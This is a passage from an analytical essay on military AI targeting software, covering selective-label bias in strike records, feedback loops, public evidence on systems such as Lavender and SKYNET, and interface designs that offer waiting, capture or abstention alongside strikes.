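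Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem with a method called contraction. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers took the people the most lenient judges had released and had the software "jail" those it rated riskiest until its jailing rate matched that of the stricter judges. They knew how everyone in this group had behaved, so they could count the missed hearings that remained. The stricter judges cut missed hearings by 9.9% compared with the lenient ones, and the software cut them by 20.1% while jailing the same number.

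Contraction works only if cases reach the judges more or less at random and some judges are much more lenient than others. The lenient judges also mustn't be unusually good at spotting hidden risks, or the software would get credit for their skill. Even then, the method can only test jailing people whom judges released, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated that software could cut the number of people jailed by about 42% with no increase in crime. They had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, though they report similar results under fairly extreme alternative assumptions.

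Comparing judges does not help with defendants so alarming that no judge releases them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes treating the experts' unanimous decision as the right answer in such cases. That seems reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but they may instead share a mistake.

### What a strike reveals and what it destroys

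In targeting, the strike is the decision that produces a label. Officers supply information about vehicles by attacking them, so the most aggressive officers leave the fullest record. A lenient judge, by contrast, supplies information about defendants by letting them go.

| The officer's decision | Was the vehicle a valid target? | What would more watching have shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | A damage assessment, which may be wrong | Nobody can know, because the vehicle is gone |
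| Declines and moves on | Usually no record | Nobody watched |
| Declines and keeps watching | Often visible on the video | On record, if somebody files it |

Only the last row yields evidence about waiting, and a strike-only list has no entry for it.

The two questions in the table differ in kind. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but stay hidden from labels that exist only as a result of the decision. With more work, investigators can find out what a pickup was carrying when a strike on it was declined, but they can only guess what a destroyed pickup would have done at dawn.

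Medicine has a close parallel. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect a patient in a coma not to recover, the patient dies and the forecast looks correct. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes can be observed. It scores the software in the ordinary way on patients whose outcome is certain. For the others, it uses experts' estimates of what would have happened, which it describes as imperfect guesses. An armed force could have officers estimate what the pickup would have done, provided it kept those estimates apart from observed facts.

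### A 90% record

In this invented example, a system nominates 1,000 vehicles. Officers strike 400, and assessors judge that 360 were valid targets, meaning that the force's own rules allowed it to attack them. The recorded rate of valid targets is therefore 90%, and a press officer could honestly quote that figure. But it leaves out the 600 nominated vehicles that officers did not strike.

If q is the unknown share of valid targets among the 600 declined vehicles, the share among all nominations is

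0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × q

If none of the declined vehicles was valid, the system was right 36% of the time. If all were valid, it was right 96% of the time. Any figure in between is consistent with the record. A commander might reasonably assume that her officers choose better than chance, so that declined vehicles were valid no more often than struck ones. That assumption lowers the top of the range to 90% but leaves the bottom at 36%.

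The range of possible accuracy rates for the software is as wide as the share of nominations that officers declined. If officers had struck 900 of the 1,000 with the same success rate, the range would be only 81% to 91%. A force that approves nearly every nomination can therefore measure its software's accuracy more precisely than one that uses the software carefully.

Comparing shifts can narrow the possible range for the share of valid nominations. Suppose two shifts each receive 500 nominations at random, so the share of valid ones should be about the same for both. The bolder shift strikes 300, of which 264 are valid, and the cautious shift strikes 100, of which 96 are valid. The bolder shift's record allows a share from 52.8% (264 of 500) to 92.8% (if all 200 that it declined were valid). The cautious shift's record allows 19.2% to 99.2%, which doesn't narrow the range further.

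Contraction would work here too. The software would drop 200 of the bolder shift's 300 strikes, and if more than 96 of the remaining 100 were valid, it would have chosen better than the cautious shift did. As with bail, the record can show that a force should have made fewer of its strikes, but it can't justify striking a kind of vehicle that every officer declined.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when differences between decision-makers determine the software's error rate exactly and when they give only a range. They consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong, and they also develop a way to train software using the range. Real shifts would rarely meet even the basic condition that cases are assigned to decision-makers at random, because night traffic differs from day traffic and commanders give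 difficult cases to experienced people.

Newer methods help most when the database contains everything that influenced the decision. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines a prediction of the missing outcomes with extra weight for recorded cases that resemble the unrecorded ones. This kind of estimate is valid if either the prediction or the weighting is right. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who know something the data leave out, and reports only ranges for those cases. Officers often have such knowledge. One may decline to strike a vehicle because of a telephone call, or because she remembers the driver from last week, and the log will record that she declined but not why.

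### When the attacker does the marking

The count of 360 valid targets in the example is also a judgment, usually made by the force that carried out the strikes. If investigators visited the sites and found that 40 of the 360 had been ordinary vehicles, the recorded share of valid targets would fall to 80% and the range would become 32% to 92%.

The Kabul strike on Zemari Ahmadi's car shows how easily a mistaken strike can be recorded as a correct one. Three days afterwards, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September 2021, a week after the *New York Times* published its reconstruction. Without that reporting, a database might still list the car as a bomb. The *Times* had security-camera footage, and few reporters will do similar work in the places where most strikes happen.

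The rules for counting the dead can also determine what a system learns from strike records. In May 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the *New York Times* that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved otherwise after their deaths. In 2016 the US intelligence director's office denied that officials treated all such men near a target as combatants. If a force did count that way, software trained on its records would learn that strikes on groups of military-age men almost never kill civilians.

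### Going back to where the last strike was

A system that trains on its own results can drift further from the truth with every round. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* for a simple model of software that tells police where to patrol. Each day, one officer visits one of two neighbourhoods, chosen with probability proportional to its recorded crimes. Any crime the officer sees there is added to the record, which makes another visit more likely, while crimes in the other neighbourhood go unseen.

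If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the model never learns this. It settles on a split that depends on chance and on the number of crimes recorded at the start. If one has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, the model eventually sends the officer to the second one every day. Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California. The busier one should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the simulation eventually sent all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't remove it.

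Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to what the police find in areas they visit often. If an officer visits one area on 90% of days and the other on 10%, the software should discard 90% of the records from the first area and 10% from the second. In the simulations this brought patrols close to the correct split, though the results for a commercial program, PredPol, stayed noisy. They assumed that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and they warn that the remedy might not work otherwise.

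The two neighbourhoods might be the coast road and the warehouse district. Strikes on the road confirm a few rocket crews, so the software sends more drones there, and after some months hardly any nominations come from the warehouses. The officer in the operations centre may conclude that the warehouses are safe. Strikes also change how people behave. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines the two effects in a model whose use changes the population it predicts and whose threshold determines which outcomes are observed. Fighters who notice that pickups get hit will switch to something else, but the strike data will still be about pickups.

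The discounting remedy also can't recover information about an action that nobody takes. A related method in survey statistics weights each record by one divided by the chance of collecting it, so a find in an area that police visit on 10% of days counts ten times. If officers chose to keep watching on 2% of nights, each of those nights would count fifty times, and a few unusual nights would dominate the estimate. If they never kept watching, the calculation would require dividing by zero. A strike-only list therefore tends to prevent the collection of data that could show whether it should include waiting.

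Software will learn more from a unit in which one officer sometimes waits when the others would strike than from a unit in which everyone is perfectly consistent. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) argues from a model of hiring decisions that software can correct the biases in past human choices only if those choices were noisy enough. Otherwise it copies the biases or makes them worse.

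### What is public about real systems

There is little public evidence that any armed force trains targeting software on the results of its strikes. Some may do so in secret, or they may rely on other labels, such as those analysts give to vehicles in drone footage. The two best-known cases involve lists of people.

Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war in Gaza, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that 90% of the predictions were correct. Ynetnews gives the same result, and both say the army approved wide use of the system afterwards. The Israeli military denies that Lavender is a list of people to attack. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully check such claims without access to the systems.

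If the account is accurate, this test was better in one respect than the one that produced the 90% in the invented example. Staff sampled people the system had marked, not those the air force had already bombed, so the labels didn't depend on who had been struck. A random sample of 300 would put the true figure between about 87% and 93%, allowing for chance. But the staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza, and affiliation alone doesn't make someone a lawful target. They also relied on the same army's intelligence, and if the software had used the same files, both could have made the same mistake. The figure would also change if officers later lowered the score at which a person counted as a target. If the 10% error rate applied to all of the reported 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been wrongly marked.

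The earlier case is an American program for finding al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. NSA's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of slides dated June 2012 from the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. Analysts started with a handful of phones belonging to known couriers and searched the records of about 55 million others for similar patterns of use. The slides The Intercept published describe a test with seven pairs of phone identifiers, in which the analysts hid each pair in turn and checked whether the software could find it.

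When the software was allowed to miss half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of other phones, according to the NSA. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) puts this at about 99,000 people. It also gives a lower rate of 0.008% from some tests, which would be about 4,400 people. The system flagged Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose reporting took him to conflict areas.

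The agency's labels came from its own earlier decisions. Its seven pairs belonged to couriers it had already found, so the test couldn't show how well the software would detect couriers who behaved differently. For more training data, analysts collected phone numbers from the agency's own reports containing the word "courier". They also scored the software by how many of its top 100 phones were "tasked", which appears to mean already under surveillance. By that measure, a list of the NSA's existing suspects would score perfectly, and a courier nobody had suspected would count as a mistake.

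Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group called the work "bad science" in Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, though he told SC Magazine that the type of algorithm was good. Some press coverage suggested that SKYNET had killed thousands of innocent people. The slides don't support that, because nobody outside the agency knows what it did with the output.

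### What better records would cost

A force could follow up the nominations that its officers decline. In the example, four hours of drone footage for each of the 600 would take 2,400 flying hours, which few commanders could spare. A random sample of 60 would take 240 hours, or ten days of one drone's time. If 18 of the 60 turned out to be valid targets, the best estimate of the valid share of all 1,000 nominations would be 54%, with a margin of about 7 points either way. The sample would narrow the range from 60 points to about 14.

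Part of that gain would disappear if observers lost track of some of the vehicles. If they lost track of 15 of the 60 and confirmed 18 others as valid, the estimate could lie between 54% and 69%, before allowing for chance. The drone would also be unavailable for other work, such as protecting a patrol.

Auditing a random sample of strikes would deal with wrong labels. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal did something similar for the *New York Times Magazine* between 2016 and 2017, visiting the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that about one in five of the strikes they could attribute to the American-led coalition had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The work took more than a year and required access to ground the enemy no longer held. An official audit would also create evidence of the force's own mistakes, so its lawyers and commanders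 have a reason to avoid one. The sample has to be random, because investigating only the strikes that attract complaints would leave out those with no surviving witnesses.

Banks can use a simpler method, which is to approve a few doubtful loans at random and see who repays. The worst result is a bad debt. A military force that struck a random tenth of its declined nominations would get equally clean data, but only by killing people its own officers had decided not to attack. Wanting better data doesn't satisfy the duty to verify a target. Limiting the random strikes to borderline vehicles wouldn't help, because those are the ones in doubt.

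Randomising the wait is easier to defend. When two vehicles look equally suspicious, neither threatens anyone immediately and only one drone is free, a coin toss could decide which vehicle is watched for another hour. Staff would then record how often the extra hour changed the officer's mind and how often the target got away. A commander who already believes that an extra hour saves lives would object to leaving the second vehicle to chance, and if she could find another drone, she would be right to send it. Some of the watched vehicles would also escape, and their occupants would later fire at somebody. The force would have to accept those losses in advance and explain them afterwards to people who had not known that the choice was random.

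## How could an interface offer waiting, capture and nonlethal action?

A force can't learn what waiting achieves until its officers have a way to order it, yet even critics of targeting software tend to describe systems without that option. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that these systems shape a decision before the human enters it. In their example, an analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the software pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target seems about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only weapons already within reach. The new option has a larger blast radius, so the officers weigh the chance of the target escaping against the extra risk to civilians. Nobody in the example asks whether a drone could follow the target. The memo recommends naming one accountable person for each engagement and keeping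 records of the system's reasoning, but it doesn't recommend software that shows anything besides strikes.

### A row for waiting

The simplest change is to list non-strike alternatives beside the strikes, with as much detail and a button that takes as little effort to press. The invented officer's screen might then look like this:

| Entry | Starts in | What it could achieve | What could go wrong |
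|---|---|---|---|
| Strike the pickup | 4 minutes | Destroys the crates | May kill two neighbours |
| Keep the drone here until six | Now | May show what the crates hold and where they go | May lose the pickup; leaves the coast road unwatched |
| Send the patrol to stop the lorry | 15 minutes | May yield prisoners and documents | Patrol may come under fire |

Each button must carry out the option it offers. "Keep the drone here" must reserve the aircraft, find a crew for the extra hours and tell the unit that expected the drone next. If the button only sends a request to another office, it is slower than the telephone call she could already make.

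Equal effort across the options matters because people take short cuts. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, a literature review within a 2026 paper, reports that people rely less on an AI's recommendation when checking it takes less effort than solving the problem themselves. It also notes that most studies of over-reliance used multiple-choice questions with one right answer, which a choice between striking and waiting seldom has.

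Showing alternatives is another remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked marketing and sales professionals to find faults in data analyses written by an AI system. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered the best performers a bonus. In a first survey of ten people, participants noticed explicit errors more often than missing steps, and nobody spotted the factors that the AI should have included in a sales forecast.

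Virk and Liu then gave 18 other people analyses divided into clear steps. For half of the eight tasks, each participant also saw two alternatives to the AI's choice at every step. On four tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most faults by a large margin, although the faults were not directly related to the alternatives. On three others, they found fewer than people who saw only the clear steps. In one of those three, the AI had to find the best price within a range but tested only one price. Eight of the nine people who saw no alternatives noticed this, compared with four of the nine who saw them. Virk and Liu suspect that the alternatives were too technical and distracted people from a simple mistake.

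With nine people in each group, these differences could be due to chance, but they are still a reason for caution about the officer's screen. A row full of road conditions and radio frequencies could draw her attention away from the children in the yard.

It is also hard to give each option equal detail honestly. Software can estimate a bomb's blast radius quite precisely, but hardly anyone has recorded how often drones lose track of pickup trucks at night. Leaving the waiting row vague makes waiting look like a weak option, while filling it with a guess makes the guess look as solid as the blast estimate. It is probably better to show a range and the number of past cases behind it, even if that number is zero.

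### How much is another hour worth?

The officer can better judge when to choose "keep watching" if the screen shows roughly how much watching is worth. Decision theorists call this the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if someone learns a fact before making it.

In this invented example, a man loading crates is 95% likely to be a combatant. The commander has assigned a loss of 100 to a wrongful strike and 10 to an escape. The expected loss of each choice is the loss from a mistake multiplied by the probability of that mistake.

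| Choice | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 5% × 100 | 5 |
| Let him go | 95% × 10 | 9.5 |
| Watch for an hour, then decide | 95% × 10% × 10 | 0.95 |

The last row assumes that the officer will know who he is after an hour and that the drone has a 10% chance of losing him. If he is a civilian, she leaves him alone. If he is a combatant and still in view, she strikes. The only remaining loss is from a combatant who gets away.

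Watching therefore improves the expected result by 4.05, and it remains the best choice until the escape risk exceeds 5 / 9.5, or about 53%. The screen could show that threshold instead of a recommendation. She can often tell whether the risk is below one half, even if she may not know whether it is 10% or 20%.

An hour of watching rarely settles everything. If it would identify only half of the civilians whom observers had mistaken for combatants, watching has an expected loss of 3.2, and striking becomes the better choice once the escape risk passes 36%. If the hour would reveal nothing, watching only adds a chance of escape. The officers in Kabul followed Zemari Ahmadi for eight hours without learning who he was, so an interface that always assumed another hour would be informative would overstate the case for waiting.

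The answer also depends on a probability that may be wrong. If the system reports 99% instead of 95%, striking has an expected loss of 1 and watching 0.99, so the screen shows a tie. If the true figure is 95%, the expected loss from striking is still about five times that from watching. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) calls AI confidence estimates "often dubious" because a classifier can be wrong and still report high confidence.

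The weights given to each outcome are moral judgements, and software can't discover them in the data. If the man's escape could mean rockets on a town, a commander might give it a weight of 100. Striking then scores better than watching whenever the escape risk is above about 5%. Somebody has to decide how many townspeople at risk equal one wrongly killed man, and an officer who acts on a single number can't see that decision. The commander should therefore set the weights, sign them, and show the officer how the answer changes when they change.

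Even with agreed values for each kind of error, an expected-loss calculation can favour an unlawful strike. Suppose the man is only 60% likely to be a combatant, the drone has to leave, and letting a combatant escape and killing a civilian are each assigned a loss of 100. Striking then has an expected loss of 40 and letting him go 60, so the calculation favours killing someone who has a 40% chance of being a civilian. The duty to treat a person as a civilian when his status is in doubt applies however great the loss from his escape. The legal check therefore has to come first, and the calculation can then help to choose among the lawful options.

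This example deals only with doubt about identity. If everyone is certain that the pickup carries rockets, striking it has no expected loss in the table, so watching can never be the better option. But following the pickup might lead to the store the rockets came from. If the commander values finding the store at 20 and the chance of finding it is one in four, watching gains 5 and loses 1 from the 10% risk that the pickup escapes. A screen that left out the value of finding the store would always favour an immediate strike on a well-identified target, even though that is the kind of target the officer might most want to follow.

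### Capture and jamming are in other people's files

A system that offers capture needs data on where patrols are, whether they have enough people and vehicles, whether the road is passable and where a prisoner would go. A system that offers jamming needs data on which equipment is free, whose radios the jamming would disrupt and who can approve it. Targeting staff don't usually have this information.

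Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found a similar problem in two other military tasks, resupplying artillery and planning air missions. They conclude that writing the software is easier than getting the data, which individual units keep in spreadsheets and slides. American forces already share the positions of their own units in near-real time, but not details such as which trucks and drivers are available. In one of their examples, software finds two free aircraft and two free pilots for a mission, but it can't tell whether the pilots are qualified to use the required missile unless somebody asks the squadron.

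A capture row could fail in the same way. The screen might show the patrol two kilometres from the lorry when the patrol has a wounded soldier aboard or has just accepted another task. If that happens twice in a week, officers will stop pressing the button. Each row therefore needs to show when it was last updated and when the option lapses. At Uruzgan, for example, the gunship that could have fired warning shots ran short of fuel while the observers watched.

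People who hold the data may also resist sharing them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that some worry others will misread the figures or find errors in them, and call these concerns reasonable. A patrol leader may also object because someone who has never seen the road could send his soldiers into danger when a screen makes them look available. The button should probably ask him and show his answer within a minute or two, rather than order the patrol out. Waiting for his answer makes capture slower than a strike, but capture would be slower without the software too.

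### Ukraine's points for prisoners

Ukraine has assigned a value to capture, although in a reward scheme rather than a targeting screen. In 2024 the government began awarding points to military units for drone strikes confirmed on video. Units spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online shop.

Capturing a Russian soldier earned Ukrainian troops ten times as many points as killing one, according to Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, an official page. An analyst who checks the videos gave the same ratio in the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* and explained that Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own. Firstpost's *How Ukraine rewards troops engaged in war* (2025) relays *New York Times* figures of 8 points for wounding a soldier, 12 for killing him and 120 for capturing him with the help of a drone.

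The reports are right about 2025, but the ratio may have changed since. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a *Washington Post* story, notes that Ukraine keeps the point values secret. The government also revises them often. A killed soldier was worth 2 points at first, then 6, then 12. Laichter (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, that short-range air defence units will now earn five times as many points for a jet-powered drone as for an ordinary one.

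Captures remained rare. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 occupiers surrendered this winter thanks to UAV-operating units* (2026), just over 100 Russians surrendered with the help of drone units in the winter of 2025–26. The ministry says drones "eliminated" 88,898 over the same months, or roughly 900 for every capture. Even if every capture had earned points at the tenfold rate, captures would have brought in only about 1% of all points. These are the ministry's own figures, and without a count from before the bonus they can't show whether it led to more captures.

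The ministry's examples suggest why there were so few. In December, a drone crew saw signs in the windows of a house where a soldier was asking to be taken prisoner. The crew passed on instructions, and ground troops detained the soldier. In January, four men left a dugout after hearing a loudspeaker on a drone, while their own side tried to kill them. In February, a Russian drone killed one of two men who were walking to surrender. *Підлетіли до позицій і наказали скласти зброю* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, describes a two-day operation near Pokrovsk that ended with three prisoners.

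The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a video from April 2026 in which an attack drone dives at a soldier in a field. He sees it only when it is very close, throws his hands above his head and starts to run. The drone killed him, and his death was an entry in the points competition. The account doesn't make clear whether he was trying to surrender. If he was, the operator, flying an explosive drone at that range and perhaps without a loudspeaker, had few ways to accept. Awarding many points for capture does little if operators have no way to take prisoners.

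Point values do seem to influence behaviour. Mykhailo Fedorov, who helped to devise the scheme and is now defence minister, told the BBC that officials can see motivation change when they change the values. One soldier complained to the BBC that units attacked already disabled vehicles to earn points. A drone commander quoted by Firstpost denied chasing points. Units could also abuse a large bonus for prisoners, for example by sending a weak patrol into a dangerous street to earn 120 points.

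None of these accounts mentions points for deciding not to strike. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Updated e-Points system*, units can earn points for reconnaissance, so the scheme rewards some watching. But a crew that watches a man for an hour and realises he is a farmer has no destroyed target to show on video.

### Letting the system decline to answer

Software can also withhold a nomination when it is unsure. In papers from 1957 and 1970 on machines that recognise printed characters, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should pass a doubtful character to a person. This is now called the reject option. If every error is 20 times as bad as passing a case on, the machine should answer only when it is at least 95% sure.

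If the commander also sets a penalty of 2 for sending a vehicle to an analyst, the same reasoning gives two thresholds. The system should nominate the vehicle for a strike only if it is at least 98% likely to be hostile, because below that the expected penalty for a wrongful strike is more than 2. It should discard the vehicle only if that likelihood is 20% or less. Between 20% and 98%, it should abstain and send the vehicle to an analyst. Without this option, a system using the same penalties would nominate everything above about 91%, including the man with the crates.

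The thresholds work only if the probabilities are right. Of 300 vehicles that a system scores at 99%, about three should be harmless. If such scores are correct only 95% of the time, about 15 are harmless, and the system abstains on none of them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that the military generally lacks tools to warn operators when an AI's output is more likely to be wrong. An unfamiliar kind of vehicle may well produce a wrong answer with a high score.

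Abstention also creates work. If the system abstains on 500 vehicles and an analyst spends ten minutes on each, that is 83 hours. A commander without enough analysts will let the system abstain less often. This can be consistent with Chow's rule, because the cost of abstaining rises when analysts are busy. Once that cost exceeds 5, a vehicle scored at 95% goes back onto the strike list.

How the screen shows an abstention matters as much as the threshold. If the vehicle disappears from the screen, the officer may assume it is harmless, as some readers of mammograms apparently did with unmarked areas. A row that reads "cannot tell: watch or send to an analyst" gives her something to do. Anduril advertises that Lattice can recommend collecting more information, which comes close to this. But a system that abstains only when its confidence is low will still propose a strike on a pickup it identifies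 with 99% confidence, even if the patrol could have stopped it.

### Talbert's safeguards

These designs help little if the officer approves the top row out of habit. Talbert proposes several ways to slow approval where a mistake can't be undone, and describes the drawbacks of each.

Where resources permit, he would have one person find targets and another authorise strikes. This takes more people and adds delay, so small units may have to use a short pause or a second check instead. In some cases, he would also hide the system's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, because seeing the score early biases that judgement towards it. Challenging a target should be as easy as accepting it, since approval becomes the default when it takes one click and questioning takes five. Finally, whoever authorises a strike should say in one sentence why this target qualifies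 now, and should pause if unable to do so. He thinks requiring a reason is useful only where commanders treat giving one as a duty.

Talbert admits that some of these safeguards could be impractical or harmful in short-staffed units, or when defenders have only seconds to respond. He expects people under pressure to find workarounds and to write the required sentence by rote. He also says no interface can protect officers' judgement if their force punishes them for exercising it.

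Research outside the military gives some support to hiding the score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes cognitive forcing, which requires people to make their own prediction before they see the AI's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that techniques of this kind reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which fits Talbert's worry about workarounds.

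Most of his safeguards apply after a strike appears on the screen, so an officer could follow every one and never consider the patrol. Small changes would make them more useful against a strike-only list. Before the list appears, the screen could show the question "What would you do about this pickup?", and she might type "follow it". The sentence she is required to write could explain why a strike is better than waiting. A stock phrase such as "meets criteria" would not do that, though officers would no doubt find another one eventually.

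Hiding the score conflicts with showing the value of another hour, because that value is calculated from the score. The officer could enter her own estimate first, then see the results for both her estimate and the system's score. If she puts the man at 80% and the system's score is 95%, watching is the best choice on either figure at a 10% escape risk, so she doesn't need to settle the disagreement.

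Tim Miller proposed in 2023 that decision aids should stop recommending one answer and show evidence for and against each possibility. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) quotes his aim of explaining "trade-offs between any set of options". For the pickup, the screen would give reasons to think the crates hold rockets and reasons to think they hold fish. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites experiments in which evidence for an alternative to the AI's answer reduced over-reliance more than evidence supporting that answer did. But the options still have to be generated, and a balanced account of three strikes would not help the user think of the patrol.

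### Token buttons, steering and lost time

Critics could say that a force will add rows for the alternatives and change nothing else. "Capture: not feasible" could appear every night because somebody typed it once and the software copies it forward. An inspector would then find an alternative on every screenshot, and the force would have a better defence after a mistaken strike than it has now. This seems to me the most serious objection, since the easiest way to meet a rule about showing alternatives is to show bad ones. Requiring a reason, a time and a name beside each "not feasible" would make copying easier to spot but wouldn't prevent it.

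A menu can also steer people towards restraint. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that an extra click or a disclaimer can slow people down at critical points. A designer who dislikes strikes could put that click on the strike button, list five mild alternatives above it and call one of them "protect civilians". If that layout steers an officer away from striking a rocket crew, it too has taken some of the judgement away from her, and people in the town may be hurt as a result. Every layout has some influence because one option has to come first. The defensible choice is for commanders to decide the layout openly and for testers to check how much it affects officers' decisions.

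Lost time is easier to estimate. If reading the non-strike rows took ten more seconds for each target, the officer who signed off on 80 an hour with Maven would get through about 65, still more than twice his rate without it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that time saved by faster ammunition planning could go towards exploring alternatives as well as towards responding faster. Commanders may prefer to spend it all on more targets, but they would be choosing to. (Choice overload is a weaker worry for two or three extra rows, and the risk that people defer too often is one that a test can measure.)

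The screen should not show the non-strike rows when a missile is incoming, because the crew could die in the time it takes to read two extra rows. A system could hide those rows whenever a threat will arrive before anyone could use them. But staff may come to treat everything as urgent. At Uruzgan, troops believed they were about to be attacked by vehicles that had been driving away from them for almost three hours. The switch to the short screen should therefore depend on a measured time to impact where one exists. Otherwise, someone should have to declare an emergency, and the declaration should lapse after a few minutes unless that person renews it.

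### What a tester could measure

For each option on the screen, a tester could count the clicks and seconds needed to order the action, and compare that time with how long the strike option stays open. She could then press "keep watching" fifty times during an exercise and record how often the drone actually stayed. Each time the screen showed capture as available, she could phone the patrol to check whether it could go in. If it could have gone in only 20 times out of 50, the screen would be offering capture mostly when it wasn't possible.

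Next she would check whether officers respond to the facts or just to the button. In a simulator, she could give different groups of 100 officers the same pickup, the same commander's prices and the same 95% estimate, but change the chance of losing sight of it. With the prices used above, watching is better at a 10% risk and striking is better at 80%. These results are invented:

| Screen | Chose to watch at 10% risk | Chose to watch at 80% risk |
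|---|---|---|
| Strikes only | 20 | 10 |
| Strikes and a "keep watching" button | 60 | 50 |
| The same button with the 53% threshold and an estimate of the risk | 70 | 15 |

The plain button adds 40 good decisions to wait and 40 bad ones, so it makes officers wait more often without helping them judge when to wait. With the threshold and the estimate, the screen adds 50 good ones and 5 bad ones. A tester who recorded only how often officers waited would prefer the plain button. She should also swap the order of the rows and change the labels for some groups, to see how many decisions depend on the layout rather than the facts.

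She would ask some officers for their options before the list appears and count how many mention the patrol unaided. Others would go straight to the list, for comparison. She would also measure counterfactual harm in both directions, so she would also count officers who would have made a justified strike but now let the rocket crew go.

Testers need to check the system's predictions against real events. If the screen showed a 10% escape risk on 100 nights when officers kept watching, the drone should have lost about ten vehicles. Twenty losses would be too many to explain by chance. To test abstention, they would plot the share of vehicles the system abstains on against its error rate on those it nominates. If it abstains on half of all vehicles and its error rate on the rest doesn't fall, it is not abstaining on the vehicles it is most likely to get wrong.

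Finally, she would read a sample of the required sentences and count how many are identical. She would repeat all the tests after six months, when officers will have learned which buttons prompt the commander to call them.
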